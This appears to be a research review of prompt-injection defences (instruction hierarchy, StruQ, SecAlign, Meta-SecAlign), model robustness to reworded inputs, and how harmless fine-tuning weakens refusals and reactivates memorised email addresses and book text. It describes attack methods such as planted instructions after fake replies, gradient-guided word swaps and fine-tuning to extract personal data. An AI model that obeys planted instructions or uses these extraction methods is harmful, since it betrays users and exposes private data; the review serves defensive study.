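In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to rank instructions by source. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's messages, then tool outputs such as web pages. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions if they fit the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales assistant should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

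Some training examples contained compatible instructions. To make these, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The correct response was the one the whole request would have produced. Other examples contained conflicting instructions. For these, the correct response was usually what the model would have written without seeing the lower-ranked instruction, or a refusal if it could not go on. To create instructions to plant in web pages, the researchers trained a second model to write text that misled the first.

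They then tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with and without these examples. The examples improved robustness by up to 63%, and by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of training, such as jailbreaks and instructions in the output of tools other than a web browser. Describing the ranking in the system prompt helped much less. General ability stayed about the same, but the model refused more often on two sets of harmless requests designed to look like attacks.

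### Separate channels for instructions and data

StruQ changes both the input and the tuning. A program outside the model takes the instruction and the data separately and joins them with reserved markers. It deletes any copy of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot forge them exactly.

The developer then tunes a base model on a modified version of an ordinary instruction dataset. Half of the examples stay the same. In the rest, if the example includes data, the developer plants an instruction from another example at the end of that data. In about half of these cases, a fake reply comes before the planted instruction, as if the model had already finished its task. The correct response always answers the original instruction and ignores the planted one.

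The table shows how often planted instructions succeeded in 208 test prompts, for versions of the same base models tuned with and without StruQ.

| Planted instruction | Llama 7B, ordinary tuning | Llama 7B, StruQ | Mistral 7B, ordinary tuning | Mistral 7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| With a phrase dismissing earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| After a fake reply, with copied markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
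| Reworded repeatedly by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Optimised using the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ cost almost nothing in usefulness. On AlpacaEval, Llama went from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral from 80.0% to 78.7%.

The figures for ordinary tuning are revealing too. A bare stray instruction worked only about one time in twenty, but an instruction that looked like a new turn in the conversation nearly always worked. Ordinary tuning evidently does teach a model something about whose instructions count, but the model recognises them by their format, which an attacker can copy. (The filter on markers accounts for part of StruQ's success in that row, so the training does not deserve all the credit.)

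*When Context Gets Root* (2026) gives a likely reason. Much of today's training data consists of conversations with labelled roles, in which models almost always obey the system message. Tuning on these conversations teaches a model to trust some labels more than others, even if nobody intended it. Correct labelling therefore matters for security, because a model gives more weight to an attacker's text if the application puts it under a trusted label.

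### Training against the wrong response

StruQ trains a model on the right response to a prompt with a planted instruction, but never on the wrong one. *SecAlign* argues that this is why optimised attacks still work against it. A model can write so many different responses that making one more likely does little to make another less likely.

SecAlign therefore uses preference training, in which each item has an input $x$ with a planted instruction, a preferred response $y_w$ that answers the real instruction, and a rejected response $y_l$ that answers the planted one. For the minutes of the parents' meeting, $y_w$ would be the summary and $y_l$ the list of biscuits. The loss is the DPO loss given earlier. Both responses already exist in the instruction dataset, so nobody has to judge them.

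In tests on Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the wrong responses to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300. The table shows how well the strongest optimised attacks worked on two models that their developers had already tuned.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

Simpler attacks succeeded more than half the time on the undefended models and never on the SecAlign versions. AlpacaEval scores did not fall, but on two other models, scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 2 to 3 points.

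SecAlign seems to improve, rather than harm, a model's handling of text that merely contains commands. When researchers asked Llama 3 8B Instruct to rewrite imperative sentences more clearly and checked 50 responses by hand, the original model treated 16% of the sentences as text to rewrite, while the SecAlign version did so for 52%.

### The cost for agents

SecAlign did much worse when some of the same researchers applied it to a larger model and tested that model as an agent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, *Meta-SecAlign* found that SecAlign cut the share of tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. Attack success fell from 14.7% to zero, but much of that drop may have occurred because the model had become less able to carry out any task, including the attacker's.

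During training, SecAlign had always put the planted instruction at the end of the input, so the model learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's own request, so the model ignored that request and returned an empty response.

Meta-SecAlign changes SecAlign in two ways. It puts about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data, so that the model can no longer identify them by position. It also has the original model write both the preferred and the rejected responses, which SecAlign took from an old dataset, so that training doesn't needlessly change the model's style. The table compares the results with those of two commercial models.

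| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | With SecAlign | With Meta-SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 92.8% |
| WASP tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent (tool use) | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
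| Attack success, WASP (attacker's task finished) | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Stray questions answered, SEP | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |

The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% has more to do with this Llama model, which often got stuck in loops of tool calls, than with the defence. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered AgentDojo completion by 1 to 2 points, which is a fairer estimate of how much it hurts performance. One of them was Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba released in April 2026. The extra training cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks on it from 26.7% to 2.2%. A recent open model can evidently still come with little protection of its own.

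GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both of which now have successors, almost never carried out planted actions in the agent tests, but they answered more than half of the stray questions in SEP, the test by Zverev and colleagues. This version of SEP is stricter than the original because it counts a failure if any of six attempts works, but the gap is still wide. Perhaps their developers trained them mainly against harmful actions and cared less about harmless digressions. Hidden filters could also explain the gap, and *Meta-SecAlign* treats the commercial figures only as reference points because the services may include defences outside the model.

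### What later tests found

The low figures for Meta-SecAlign come from fixed attacks, which are not adapted to the defence. When the researchers optimised attacks against the defended models, which requires access to the model's weights, the attacks succeeded 20.7% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 47.1% on Llama 3.3 70B. These rates are still high, though well below the 87.0% and 98.1% for the undefended versions. According to *Meta-SecAlign*, newer attacks that use search or reinforcement learning also beat it and similar defences.

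Ranking instructions by source has also proved less reliable than the first results suggested. *IHEval* (2025) tested mainstream models on nine tasks in which instructions of different rank either agreed or conflicted, and found that the models struggled to recognise which had priority. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that six leading models of the time could not consistently put the system message above the user's, even when the two disagreed only about formatting. The models tended to favour certain kinds of instruction regardless of who gave them, and further fine-tuning helped only modestly.

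These two results do not contradict the low attack rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It is easier to teach a model to disregard instructions in a web page than to weigh a user's instructions against a developer's, because the user and developer both have some right to give orders, while instructions in a web page usually should not be obeyed at all.

Some researchers now want finer rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that no published method had trained a model on more than three or four ranks. It proposes five ranks and a loss that accounts for the severity of each violation, so that a tool's output overriding a safety rule counts as worse than a conflict between lower ranks.

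### Is instruction tuning itself to blame?

Tuned models obey planted instructions mostly because their tuning never shows them an instruction they should ignore. The best evidence comes from *StruQ*, which compares two versions of Llama 7B tuned from the same base model on the same instruction dataset. For one version, the tuning also included examples of planted instructions that the model should ignore. That version almost never obeyed planted instructions under the simpler attacks, while the other obeyed them in up to 96% of cases. The two were about equally useful, so learning to follow instructions does not by itself make a model obey planted ones.

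Instruction following is still part of the cause. A model that cannot follow instructions, such as one trained with Jatmo for a single task, gives an attacker almost nothing to exploit. The optimised attacks show that training gives a model, at best, a strong tendency to keep instructions separate from data. A database that receives commands and data separately cannot confuse them, but a language model reads both in one sequence. This is why Zverev and colleagues and Geng and colleagues expect a full solution to need a different architecture.

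Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not settle every case, because users sometimes want a model to act on what a document asks. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file of notices from the landlord and adjust the rent payment to match. The agent can treat the new rent as a fact and change the amount. If the notice also asked tenants to pay into a different bank account, whether the agent should comply would depend on whether the notice was genuine and how much the user meant to leave to the landlord. The models that Wallace and colleagues trained learned to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool output, which is safer here but would also block a genuine change of account.

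## Are tuned models more easily misled by altered wording?

An attacker can also mislead a model by changing letters, words or phrases in a text while keeping its meaning, even when the text contains no instruction.

Instruction tuning makes some models more vulnerable to altered wording, but not all. In tests since 2024 that compared tuned models with their base versions, the tuned models usually reacted more to typos and paraphrases in open-ended requests, but mostly less to changes in the layout of multiple-choice questions. Misspellings in the text of the multiple-choice questions hurt some tuned models more than their base versions and others less.

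### Attacks that keep the meaning

Letter-level attacks misspell words, word-level attacks swap in near-synonyms, and phrase-level attacks rewrite whole phrases or sentences. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, give a word-level example for T5, a Google language model judging whether a review was positive. The review complained about an expensive lunch and a waitress who got two orders wrong. The attack roughly kept the meaning when it changed "lunch" to "brunch" and "think" to "imagining", but not when it changed "pickles" to "marinated" and "messed up" to "eventhough up". A person would still recognise a complaint, but the text is no longer good English, so some of the failures such attacks cause are understandable.

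This attack needs access to the model's weights. It represents the sentence as a list of numbers $e$ and computes the gradient $v$, the direction in which a small change to $e$ would raise the loss fastest. It then tries similar words in place of an influential one. If replacement $j$ changes the representation to $e_j$, its score is

$$\frac{\left|(e_j-e)\cdot v\right|}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If $v$ is (3, 4), a replacement that shifts the sentence by (1, 0) scores 0.6 and one that shifts it by (0, 1) scores 0.8, so the attack keeps the second replacement and moves on to another word.

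In a sentiment task, the prompt contains a review and an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" An attacker usually controls only the review, because the developer writes the instruction. Sensitivity to the instruction's wording is more often a reliability problem, since honest users phrase the same request in many ways. It also affects safety tests, because testers who use different wordings may get different results.

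### T5 and Flan-T5

Yang and colleagues compared T5 with Flan-T5, a version that Google had instruction-tuned on over a thousand tasks. Both models are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers fine-tuned each model on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, and then altered the wording of reviews to try to mislead the models.

| Size | T5 accuracy, before → after attack | Flan-T5 accuracy, before → after attack | Attack success, T5 | Attack success, Flan-T5 |
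|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 84.8% → 12.6% | 84.5% → 8.8% | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| 220M | 80.1% → 4.4% | 87.8% → 10.0% | 94.6% | 88.6% |
| 770M | 90.5% → 15.4% | 91.4% → 11.7% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| 3B | 91.5% → 32.6% | 92.3% → 23.3% | 64.4% | 74.9% |
| 11B | 93.5% → 49.0% | 91.2% → 31.0% | 47.5% | 66.0% |

Attack success is the share of correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones, so higher accuracy before the attack does not necessarily count against a model. Flan-T5 did worse than plain T5 at four of the five sizes. The 11B result is doubtful because another table in the paper attributes the Flan-T5 11B figures to plain T5 11B. The gap at 770M is small but probably not just noise. When Yang and colleagues varied the numerical precision and training method of T5 770M, attack success stayed between 81.3% and 83.5%, below Flan-T5's 87.3%.

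They conclude that instruction tuning can make a model easier to compromise. They suggest that because Flan-T5 was tuned on datasets similar to IMDB, it may have learned more about such reviews, which made it easier for the attack to find the words that mattered most.

That overlap makes the conclusion hard to generalise. Flan-T5 was trained on this kind of task during instruction tuning and again on IMDB, while T5 was trained on it only on IMDB. The extra training could explain the difference even if tuning on unrelated instructions had no effect. A task unlike anything in Flan's tuning data would be a better test. Yang and colleagues attacked T5 on four other datasets but reported the comparison with Flan-T5 only for IMDB.

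The type of model mattered more than tuning. The same attack changed only 13.5% of Llama 7B's correct answers to wrong ones. Llama, like most current assistants, uses only a decoder, whereas T5 also has a separate encoder for its input.

### Instructions worded in a new way

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) kept the input fixed and changed the instruction. They had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 instructions for tasks in two benchmarks, then compared these with wordings the models had seen during tuning.

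| Model | Accuracy, familiar wording | Accuracy, new wording | Largest drop for one type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 5.5 points (yes/no questions) |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 15.7 points (choosing a category) |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6% | 49.8% | 11.4 points (yes/no questions) |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 3.4 points (question answering) |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 14.0 points (choosing a category) |

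(The paper's text puts the average drop at over five points, but the overall figures in its table average 3.8.)

Performance varied widely around these averages, depending on the wording. For Flan-T5 11B on question answering, the standard deviation rose from 1.8 points with familiar instructions to 8.5 with new ones, so an unlucky choice of words could lower performance far more than the average drop. The gap between familiar and new wordings did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

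Sun and colleagues also gave Flan-T5 11B familiar instructions for the wrong task. On average, the model did better with these than with correct instructions in unfamiliar wording. This is strong evidence that it depended on familiar phrasing, although the wrong instructions still specified the right answer format. The model may have inferred the task from the input and used the instruction mainly to determine the format of its answer.

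The experiment did not include base models. The familiar instructions might have been clearer than the students' instructions, and if so, a model that had seen neither set would also show a gap.

### Base and tuned versions compared

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, did test base models. Their index measures how much the probability of a response changes when someone rewords the prompt. For $N$ wordings $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of one request, with $y_j$ for the model's response to $x_j$ and $L_j$ for its length in tokens, the sensitivity is

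$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\left|\ln P(y_j\mid x_i)-\ln P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

If a 20-token response becomes a thousand times less likely under another wording, that pair of wordings contributes about 0.35 (ln 1000 / 20) to the index. The table shows the index for each base model and its tuned version.

| Model | Typos, open-ended requests | Paraphrases, open-ended requests | New layout, multiple choice |
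|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.146 → 0.246 | 0.252 → 0.660 | 1.120 → 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.123 → 0.184 | 0.249 → 0.413 | 1.106 → 1.048 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.180 → 0.195 | 0.242 → 0.296 | 1.222 → 1.464 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.355 → 0.646 | 0.281 → 0.633 | 1.672 → 1.499 |

All four tuned models were more sensitive to typos and paraphrases in open-ended requests, but three of them were less sensitive to the layout of multiple-choice questions.

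A higher index does not always mean a worse answer. The index rises when a model expresses the same idea in different words, and it can rise when the model gives the same response with different confidence. Tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on fewer responses, which could raise the index without making them less reliable.

Because the released models had also gone through preference training, the researchers isolated the effect of instruction tuning by training Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the Flan data alone. Sensitivity to multiple-choice layouts fell to 0.229 for Llama 2 and 0.668 for Mistral, well below the base models, while sensitivity to typos in open-ended requests rose to 0.317 and 0.284. The researchers note that the Flan data contain many multiple-choice questions in varied layouts. Tuning apparently made the models steadier only where the training data were varied.

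In a larger experiment a year later, the same team (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*) tuned five base models on three datasets and varied the weight the loss gave to prompt and response tokens. Ordinary tuning, which counts only the response, gave the least sensitive model in just one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. It often made the model more sensitive than its base version, including Llama 3 8B on all three datasets. Giving the response less weight consistently reduced sensitivity, which suggests that fitting the responses too closely is part of the problem. The test prompts were variants of prompts from one of the three tuning datasets, so models tuned on that dataset may have learned responses to the original wordings, but this cannot explain why Llama 3 8B also became more sensitive when tuned on the other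 two.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found the opposite in 50 open models. They split a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, then measured how much these contributions changed after small edits to the prompt's template, such as putting "Answers" in capitals. The contributions changed less in tuned models than in base models. This agrees with most of the layout results in *POSIX*. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it does not contradict the results for open-ended requests.

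None of these studies altered only the text that a model had to judge. Kodavali and Singh (2026) came closer in *LANTERN* by putting typos in half the words of each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so the last column, calculated from their results, shows what share of each model's margin over guessing remained after the typos were added.

| Model | Base version, clean → typos | Tuned version, clean → typos | Margin kept, base / tuned |
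|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.6% → 44.6% | 56.9% → 52.3% | 80% / 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 61.8% → 58.3% | 50.2% → 43.6% | 91% / 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% → 57.7% | 68.0% → 60.9% | 85% / 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1% → 52.7% | 59.6% → 53.9% | 81% / 83% |

Only the Gemma 7B result clearly favours one version, the base model. The other differences are small, given that scores varied by up to about one point when Kodavali and Singh generated the altered questions with different random seeds. They describe tuned models as more resilient, but they base this on a different test that changed what the instruction asked for, such as the number of answers.

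More capable models have the same weakness. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, lost about as much accuracy as open models when researchers altered words or added context, although padding the prompt did little harm. Scores on altered benchmarks can also fall for reasons other than wording. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the tuned version of Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3% between two sets of mathematics problems, but the second set changes the problems themselves.

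### Does tuning on varied or messy instructions help?

Sun and colleagues tried to fix the problem by teaching models to treat paraphrases alike. They had GPT-4 paraphrase instructions from the tuning data and placed a short string of trainable numbers, called a soft prompt, before the input. Training adjusted only these numbers and penalised the model for making different predictions after an instruction and its paraphrase.

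The remedy helped modestly. On BIG-bench Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, accuracy with new wordings rose from 51.9% to 53.7% for Flan-T5 3B and from 42.9% to 46.6% for Alpaca 7B. Accuracy with familiar wordings hardly changed, so the gap narrowed by about half for Flan-T5 and about 70% for Alpaca. Without the penalty, the soft prompt barely helped. Training all the weights on the paraphrases made things worse, evidently because it damaged other abilities. Flan-T5's accuracy with new wordings fell to 42.3%.

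In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) damaged some of the instructions used for tuning by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words, then tested the models on benchmarks with similar damage. The table shows accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, first with the original instructions and then with every instruction damaged.

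| Model | Base | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned with half the instructions damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 66.7% → 54.9% | 66.8% → 50.6% | 67.0% → 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% → 55.0% | 63.0% → 56.5% | 62.7% → 56.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 82.7% → 68.1% | 83.8% → 70.8% | 83.3% → 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.3% → 68.1% | 81.8% → 70.1% | 81.2% → 70.6% |

Clean tuning made Qwen-2.5 7B more fragile, and including damaged instructions undid the harm. For the other three models, clean tuning already gave better results than the base model on damaged instructions, and including damaged ones changed accuracy by half a point or less. Messy training data therefore seem cheap and occasionally useful, but they are not a dependable defence. (The paper's mathematics results are hard to trust, because accuracy collapses when a quarter of the instructions are damaged and then recovers as more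 are.)

Developers can also have a model repair a damaged instruction before following it. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked better on average than the other remedies it tested, including combining several answers. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) instead trained models to withstand disturbances inside their hidden layers, which made them more robust to paraphrases without lowering their benchmark scores.

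### Familiar phrasing, or more accuracy to lose?

Tuned models may be fragile because they tie what they have learned to the phrasings in their tuning data. Or they may only look fragile because they start from a higher accuracy, so they can lose more points than a base model while keeping the same share of their correct answers.

Higher starting accuracy cannot fully explain why tuned models lose more. Qwen-2.5 7B had almost the same accuracy before and after clean tuning, yet the tuned version did 4.3 points worse on damaged instructions. The tuned Gemma 7B started with lower accuracy than its base version and still lost more. Flan-T5 had a higher attack success rate even though that measure counts only initially correct answers. The explanation does fit Llama 3.1 70B, whose tuned version lost slightly more accuracy than the base version on damaged instructions but remained more accurate.

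Familiar phrasing is a good explanation for the results of Sun and colleagues and for the steadiness of the Flan-tuned models on multiple-choice layouts. It also implies that training a model on one fixed instruction should tie it to that wording, but Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, found otherwise in small models. Choi trained Qwen3 models to judge search results using a single instruction. At 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, performance varied 54% to 71% less across unseen paraphrases than it had before training. At 8 billion, sensitivity did not change reliably, but it did depend on which instruction Choi had trained with. Learning a task well may make a small model steadier even if it also learns the wording.

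Choi trained for one task, so the result may not carry over to general instruction tuning. The result also depended on how answers were scored. On a shopping task, the 8B model seemed to become more sensitive to altered wording when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two allowed answers.

Familiar phrasing also explains little about the results on misspelt reviews, where the instruction stays the same. The closest to a fair comparison for those is still the Llama 2 13B sentiment test, in which the base and chat versions began with similar accuracy and the chat version ended 28 points lower. But the attacks came from other tuned models, which may have put the chat version at a disadvantage.

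A better experiment would start with one base model and two sets of instructions, A and B, for the same tasks. Researchers would tune one copy of the model on A and another on B, then test both copies and the base model on both sets. If phrasing matters, each copy should do better on the set it trained on. Clearer writing in one set could not produce that pattern, because it would help both copies on that set.

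To rule out the effect of higher starting accuracy, the researchers would count only questions that all three models answered correctly before the change. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) uses a similar measure under a different kind of stress, blocking the tokens a model is most likely to write. With the mildest blocking, the tuned Qwen2.5 7B kept 48% of its correct answers to mathematics problems and the base version kept 8%, but the tuned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B kept about the same share as each other. On factual questions, the gap between tuned and base versions was small in every model family.

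The experiment would also need an attacker that searches for new changes against each model separately. The paired tests of wording from 2025 and 2026 altered the text at random or used paraphrases written in advance. Misspelling half the words in a question lowered the scores of the models in *LANTERN* by 3 to 11 points, whereas the targeted word swaps of Yang and colleagues cut the accuracy of T5 770M from 90.5% to 15.4%. The tasks and models differ, but random typos are clearly a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

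## Can later harmless training undo the protection?

Many companies train a released assistant further on their own data, for example to answer customers' questions. This fine-tuning changes the weights that earlier tuning adjusted, so it could undo the model's protections even if the new data are harmless.

Experiments since 2023 show that later harmless training can undo the protection. Short training runs on ordinary data have weakened refusals, made memorised text extractable again and made assistants more likely to mishandle users' details. The damage varies greatly with the data, and some of the data that researchers call harmless are not entirely harmless.

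### Weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested two now-obsolete models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained each model for one pass on public sets of everyday instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

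| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Training on harmful data did far more damage than training on harmless data. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 91.8%. But a company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data has less reason to check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

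Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that data rewarding only helpful answers may make it less likely to refuse. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, still about four times the original 5.5%.

Narrower data can have the same effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that attacks succeeded more often on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code.

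Very little harmless training data is enough to undo the protection. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained safety-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, and attack success rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples and examples whose gradients conflict little with safety did about as much damage as high-conflict examples, which counts against some researchers' earlier explanation that a few unusual high-conflict examples were to blame.

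Guo and colleagues then looked for the missing refusals inside the model. At each layer, they converted the model's internal state into a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ that it might write first. With $R$ for a set of tokens typical of refusals and $C$ for a set typical of compliance, the margin in favour of refusing is

$$m=\max_{t\in R} z_t-\max_{t\in C} z_t$$

If the best refusal token scores 12 and the best compliance token scores 9, the margin is 3 and the model is more likely to refuse than comply. If further training raises the refusal score to 13 and the compliance score to 15, the margin falls to −2 and the model is more likely to comply, even though the refusal score rose.

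On harmful requests, the trained models' refusal scores still tended to rise through the later layers, but their compliance scores tended to rise earlier and higher. Swapping internal states between the models before and after training showed that the final layer had the most influence on whether they refused or complied. A few safety examples restored the refusals. These results suggest that the training overrode the refusals without erasing what they depend on.

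Guo and colleagues also cite the finding that making responses open with refusal-style words cut attack success by 50% without any training. This is weaker evidence, because a response that opens like a refusal tends to continue as one whether or not the model has detected any harm.

Two training methods, including LoRA, reduced the early damage, but both became less effective as the amount of harmless data grew. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

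### Lost safety, or a new way of answering?

Asante and colleagues trained the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on mathematics or code, then repeated the test with five jailbreak instructions. The table shows the share of immoral acts that each model judged acceptable.

| Model | Before | After mathematics | After code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 10.2% | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Base 13B | 22.3% | 31.1% | 42.2% |
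| Chat 7B | 45.1% | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| Chat 13B | 38.3% | 90.1% | 84.1% |

The most striking change, from 10.2% to 91.8%, was in Llama 2 Base 7B, which had no safety training to lose. Before the mathematics training, the model may simply have tended to answer "wrong" whatever the act, and afterwards it may have called nearly everything acceptable. The measure covers only immoral acts, so it cannot distinguish a change in moral judgement from a change in the model's default answer.

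Mathematics training seems to have taught the base model to answer questions like those in the sentiment task, so the result doesn't clearly show that the training damaged its ability to answer. Before the training, the model got almost no clean sentences right on that task. Afterward, altered wording lowered its accuracy by 34.5 points, so it must have got at least 34.5% of the clean sentences right. The training may also have taught the model to follow the jailbreak instructions, which a model that ignores its prompt can't do.

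The chat results are better evidence of lost safety, because those models had been trained for safety and all four rates ended above 84%. But without a control, it is unclear how much of the rise the jailbreak instructions caused.

The Enron test shows more directly how much protection survived. The table gives results with 200 tokens of preceding text, and average leakage again includes partial addresses.

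| Model | Average leakage | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 2.12% | 0.07% |
| Chat 7B | 0.00% | 77.1% |
| Chat 7B, after mathematics | 0.38% | 33.6% |
| Chat 7B, after code | 0.02% | 59.4% |
| Base 13B | 1.91% | 0.24% |
| Chat 13B | 0.02% | 58.1% |
| Chat 13B, after mathematics | 0.71% | 36.0% |
| Chat 13B, after code | 0.08% | 46.1% |

Mathematics training cut the 7B chat model's refusals by more than half, but the model still leaked less than a fifth as much as its base version. In the 13B chat model, the same training raised leakage to over a third of the base model's rate. It also raised the rate for whole email addresses from zero to 0.30%, half the base model's rate. Code training did much less harm. Neither dataset was about email, so the chat models had evidently kept some of the addresses, or at least the ability to guess them.

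Task training also tended to make the chat models more sensitive to altered wording. In 10 of 12 comparisons, altered wording reduced their accuracy more after training than before, although the drop can also grow because a model has become better at the clean task.

### Memories within reach again

Fine-tuning can also help a model recall what it memorised in pretraining. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, showed this with a deliberate attack. They fine-tuned models on a few real pairs of names and email addresses, then asked for other people's addresses. Fine-tuning on 30 pairs raised the share of Enron addresses that GPT-2 XL produced from 0.11% to 35.19%. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 69.9% after ten pairs.

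Much of this may have been guesswork, because a few examples are enough to teach a model the usual pattern of Enron addresses. On addresses outside Enron's domain, GPT-2 XL's rate rose from 0.19% to 3.71%. The relative increase is still large, but the leak is far smaller than the headline figure suggests.

A later attack can work without real addresses. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on answers the models had generated themselves, and recovered 6 to 21 percentage points more of the target addresses than before this training.

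As a control, the researchers applied the same weight changes to two matched models, only one of which had previously seen the targets. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the model that had seen them and did not rise in the other. If the training had merely improved guessing, recovery should have risen in both. But the attack worked much less well when the pairings were random, so it seems to have depended on a helpful pattern as well as memorization. It also weakened sharply after the researchers used a method designed to make a model forget.

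Tests on memorised books cover the whole sequence from base model to tuned model to fine-tuned model. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to expand plot summaries into the books' actual passages. They then gave the models summaries of other books, collected 100 responses to each summary, and measured the share of each book's words that the responses reproduced in matching runs of at least five words.

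Llama 3.1 405B Base reached 92.0% on this measure. The instruction-tuned version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. After training on novels by Haruki Murakami, it scored between 49.7% and 80.3% on books by other authors. Training on one novelist's work brought back much of the text that instruction tuning had hidden.

Three commercially important models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, behaved similarly. Before the training, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of the words in 81 books, and never more than 26 words in a row. After training on Murakami alone, the three models reproduced an average of 48.5% of the words in books by other authors. That average exaggerates continuous copying, since 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 6% were in runs of 50 or more. But the models copied a few famous books extensively. For example,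 GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, reactivated memorized text about as well as training on Murakami's, while training on machine-written stories barely did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training text must overlap with the pretraining data to have this effect. But the machine-written stories may also have differed from novels in style, so newly written literary fiction would be a fairer comparison.

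This training is harmless in the sense that a writing service might plausibly use it. But it rewards a model for reproducing published passages word for word, which is close to the behaviour that the test measures. A developer can't tell from the data's topic what behaviour the training will teach.

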